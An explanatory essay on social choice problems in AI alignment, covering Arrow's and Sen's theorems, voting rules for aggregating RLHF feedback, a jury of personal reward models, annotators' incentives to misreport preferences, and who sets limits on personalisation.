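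*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a weaker guarantee that avoids this difficulty. When a model repeatedly chooses between two responses, nobody should do worse on average than if it had chosen at random. This compares each person only with their own baseline, so tripling someone's utilities doesn't affect whether the guarantee is met. Using preferences fitted for 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, the paper found that maximising total welfare harmed some of them, as did ordinary RLHF. Enforcing the guarantee prevents this but lowers average welfare. Many policies can satisfy it, though, and the paper picks one by maximising a weighted sum of utilities, which again requires a common scale.

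### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting rule lets developers train AI through RLHF while treating everyone equally. Two companies could therefore produce differently aligned models from people with the same preferences. Mishra suggests that companies publish their voting rules or agree on a shared rule.

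An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the rule can matter. Twenty-three voters rank three options:

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

C wins under Borda with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. C is eliminated first, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which here breaks the majority cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B.

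All three rules treat voters equally, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out equal treatment. It also doesn't make all rules equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule based on rankings has to relax independence to avoid giving one person or a small group too much power. Many rules remain, and social choice theorists study their strengths and weaknesses. For example, suppose 52% of voters prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If the 52% divide equally between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins a vote that counts only first choices. Instant runoff avoids this, because when one floor is eliminated, its votes move to the other. This is useful for chatbots, which often produce near-identical answers. Dai and Fleisig also reject the conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable,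 because the conditions that matter depend on the decision.

Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from a 1970 theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide a private matter. In an adaptation of his example, an assistant can send a crude joke to a prudish user, to a user who likes crude jokes, or to nobody. The prudish user would prefer that nobody got it, but would rather receive it than have the other user receive it. The other user would most like the prudish user to get it, and would least like nobody to get it. If each user decides whether to receive the joke, the prudish user refuses and the other accepts, so it goes to the user who likes crude jokes. But both users would prefer that it went to the prudish user.

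Mishra concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that developers should align models narrowly with particular groups. The theorem doesn't support such a general claim. It shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, and a narrow group with two members can have the same conflict. Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce a conflict, because one of the statements meets every condition under the rankings in the paper.

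Sen's theorem helps show what personalisation leaves out. A system that lets each user choose their own replies ignores what users want other people to receive. Most people would accept this for crude jokes, but fewer would accept it for instructions on making a weapon. Calling an output private therefore involves a judgement about whose preferences should count.

### A jury of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes an explicit vote among personal reward models. The method has three stages:

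1. Fit each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared basis scores, as in the low-rank methods described earlier.
2. When the system has a decision to make, prompt a language model for a varied set of candidates. Select some of the personal reward models as a jury, have each one rank every candidate, and apply a voting rule to pick the winner.
3. As society's values change, ask new people some of the original questions. Fit their weights while keeping the basis scores fixed, and add their reward models to the pool of jurors.

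Updating the jury takes little compute because each new juror needs only a few weights. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-duplicate options have little effect on its outcome.

Freedman tested the method with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each annotator weighted six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority, and Freedman set the typical weights by hand to follow broad historical trends. The fitted reward models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true rewards. Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions. The table shows which numbered answer won most often under instant runoff across 200 random draws of each jury. Brackets show the Borda or Copeland result where it differed.

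| Jury | Gender equality | Marriage | Witchcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20th century | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 21st century | 3 | 9 (Borda: 1) | 9 (both: 4) |
| Equal mixture | 6 (both: 8) | 4 (both: 6) | 3 |

On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under instant runoff and the 20th-century jury's favourite under Borda and Copeland. The jurors' rankings were the same under each rule, so the voting rule caused the difference. The result also depended on which centuries the jurors came from. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often the choice of rule would matter with real people.

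The jury still has to aggregate preferences, but it does so explicitly. Arrow's theorem still applies, since the method combines rankings of several shared options. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A wins under instant runoff, but if nobody had proposed B, C would have beaten A by 15 votes to 8. The language model that writes the list of candidates can therefore affect the outcome without casting a vote. The ballots also don't record how much people care, because multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten leaves their ranking unchanged.

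An explicit vote has practical advantages. Anyone with access to the ballots can check how each juror ranked the candidates, and a developer can change the rule without retraining the reward models. Freedman also argues that a jury's flaws would be harder for a policy to exploit than a single reward model's, though the experiments don't test this.

The method's main guarantee concerns how well the jury keeps up with changing values. If developers keep the jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment, then

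$$W_1(\hat\mu_t,\mu_t) \;\le\; \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

$\mu_t$ is the distribution of values in the current population, and $\hat\mu_t$ is the jury's. $W_1$ measures the average distance values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and δ is the most the population can change between rounds. With δ = 0.02, keeping five rounds adds at most 0.04 to the error. Keeping fewer rounds makes the jury more current but smaller, which increases the sampling error. At the rate Freedman expects, halving the sampling error with six basis scores would take more than 30 times as many jurors.

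The bound measures values only along the fixed basis scores, so it would miss a new moral concern that those scores don't capture. It also doesn't determine which voting rule to use. Freedman acknowledges that the jury's composition and the voting rule are normative choices, and warns that an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative results.

### Why people exaggerate

Shared decisions can give people a reason to misreport what they want, because exaggerating feedback that affects everyone's replies can bring the result closer to their own preference. If feedback affects only a user's own replies, a false answer generally makes those replies worse.

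Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves 3, while two others give it 6. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5, but the first evaluator can bring it down to 4 by reporting 0. With the median, the result is 6 either way, so lying doesn't help the first evaluator.

Comparisons don't prevent manipulation either. In the earlier vote on colours, red won 7 comparisons and blue 6. If two of blue's three supporters falsely rank green above red, red wins only 5 and blue still wins 6, so blue gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes that collecting feedback is partly a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who act in their own interests.

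Combining separate rewards for each person doesn't solve the problem. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences under both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average welfare. Their example for average welfare has two labellers and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Labeller 1 values only detail, and labeller 2 values only warmth.

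| | Detail | Warmth | Honest total | Total if labeller 1 claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | **0.75** |

By lying, labeller 1 gets reply B, which raises their own utility from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers labeller 2's from 0.5 to zero. With more labellers, the damage can be much greater. In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can provably make the welfare-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad.

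A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. For example, suppose each of 40 labellers gets 1 from their own favourite reply and nothing from anyone else's, while a compromise gives everyone 0.99. Following one labeller gives an average of 0.025, and if the rule chooses between two fixed options, the compromise may not be one of them.

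They get around this by allowing a small incentive to lie and restricting the problem. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median for each feature and chooses a policy that does well even under pessimistic estimates. It assumes a policy can vary each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for language, where more detailed text is usually longer. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeller, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover the range of possible policies well.

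The median is hard to manipulate because extreme weights don't move it further than moderate ones, but this also means it doesn't reflect how strong real preferences are. If 60% of people have a weight of −0.1 on detail and 40% have a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 but the mean is 0.34, so the method would avoid detail even though adding it would increase average welfare. The method's guarantee of near-optimal welfare with many labellers relies on the median approaching the mean, which doesn't happen in a population like this one.

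*Algorithmic Impact* studies random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each decision and follows their preference. People gain nothing by lying about their preferences, because a person's report matters only when the system is going to follow it. But suppose 10% of people prefer one option by 10 points, while the other 90% prefer the alternative by 1. The first option has the higher average utility, but random dictatorship picks it only 10% of the time. The researchers prove that the welfare loss has no upper limit in the worst case, although it was limited in the four datasets of human choices they examined.

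The same paper finds that ordinary RLHF can also be strategyproof if annotators always choose the response they value more and the model faces the same pairs of responses as in training. In this analysis, the model chooses each response as often as annotators did, which is equivalent to following a randomly chosen annotator. The colour example differs because the top-scoring response is always chosen, so incentives to lie depend partly on how strongly developers optimise the reward.

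Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing for RLHF than for elections, because RLHF involves so many possible responses and produces a scoring function instead of a single winner. That seems reasonable for crowdworkers comparing everyday replies, who have little to gain from lying. The argument is less reassuring when an organised group knows its answers will help decide what an assistant may write about politics. A few people can also have a lot of influence, as at Anthropic, where about 20 crowdworkers supplied most of the data.

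### Who sets the limits on personalisation?

The limits on personalisation are a shared decision, because a limit that each user could switch off wouldn't protect anyone else. Halpern and colleagues note that the risk of narrowed information, discussed earlier, has led to calls for such limits. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues examined limits on personalisation in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024).

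In practice, the company that builds the system sets many of these limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. An earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, made a warm, empathetic style the default and explained how it could be adapted. A separate section on limits, "Stay in bounds", balanced users' autonomy against the risk of facilitating harm and was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request.

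The distinction between an adaptable style and limits set by the company fits the three earlier cases fairly well. The nervous presenter can ask for bluntness, and a patient can say which side effects matter most. But people who receive a misleading leaflet didn't make the request, so their protection depends on how OpenAI defines and weighs harm. A personalised reward model could help the system serve its user better within those limits, but it wouldn't determine where the limits should be.

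Even a widely accepted limit, such as one on toxic language, requires someone to decide whose judgement counts. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. Raters disagreed about the same response in 85% of cases, counting differences of a single point. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did.

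Ali and colleagues then trained models on these ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating of each response. Keeping every rating also provided about three times as many labels, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company's choice of how to combine the ratings also affects how toxic its model will be.

A company doesn't have to make these decisions alone. Conitzer and colleagues suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers select members to represent a whole population, or letting the people affected vote for representatives. An assembly could set a limit on misleading political leaflets after hearing from campaigners and readers. Its members would probably still disagree, so they would need a voting rule. Somebody would also have to decide whether people in other countries who use the same system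 get a vote.
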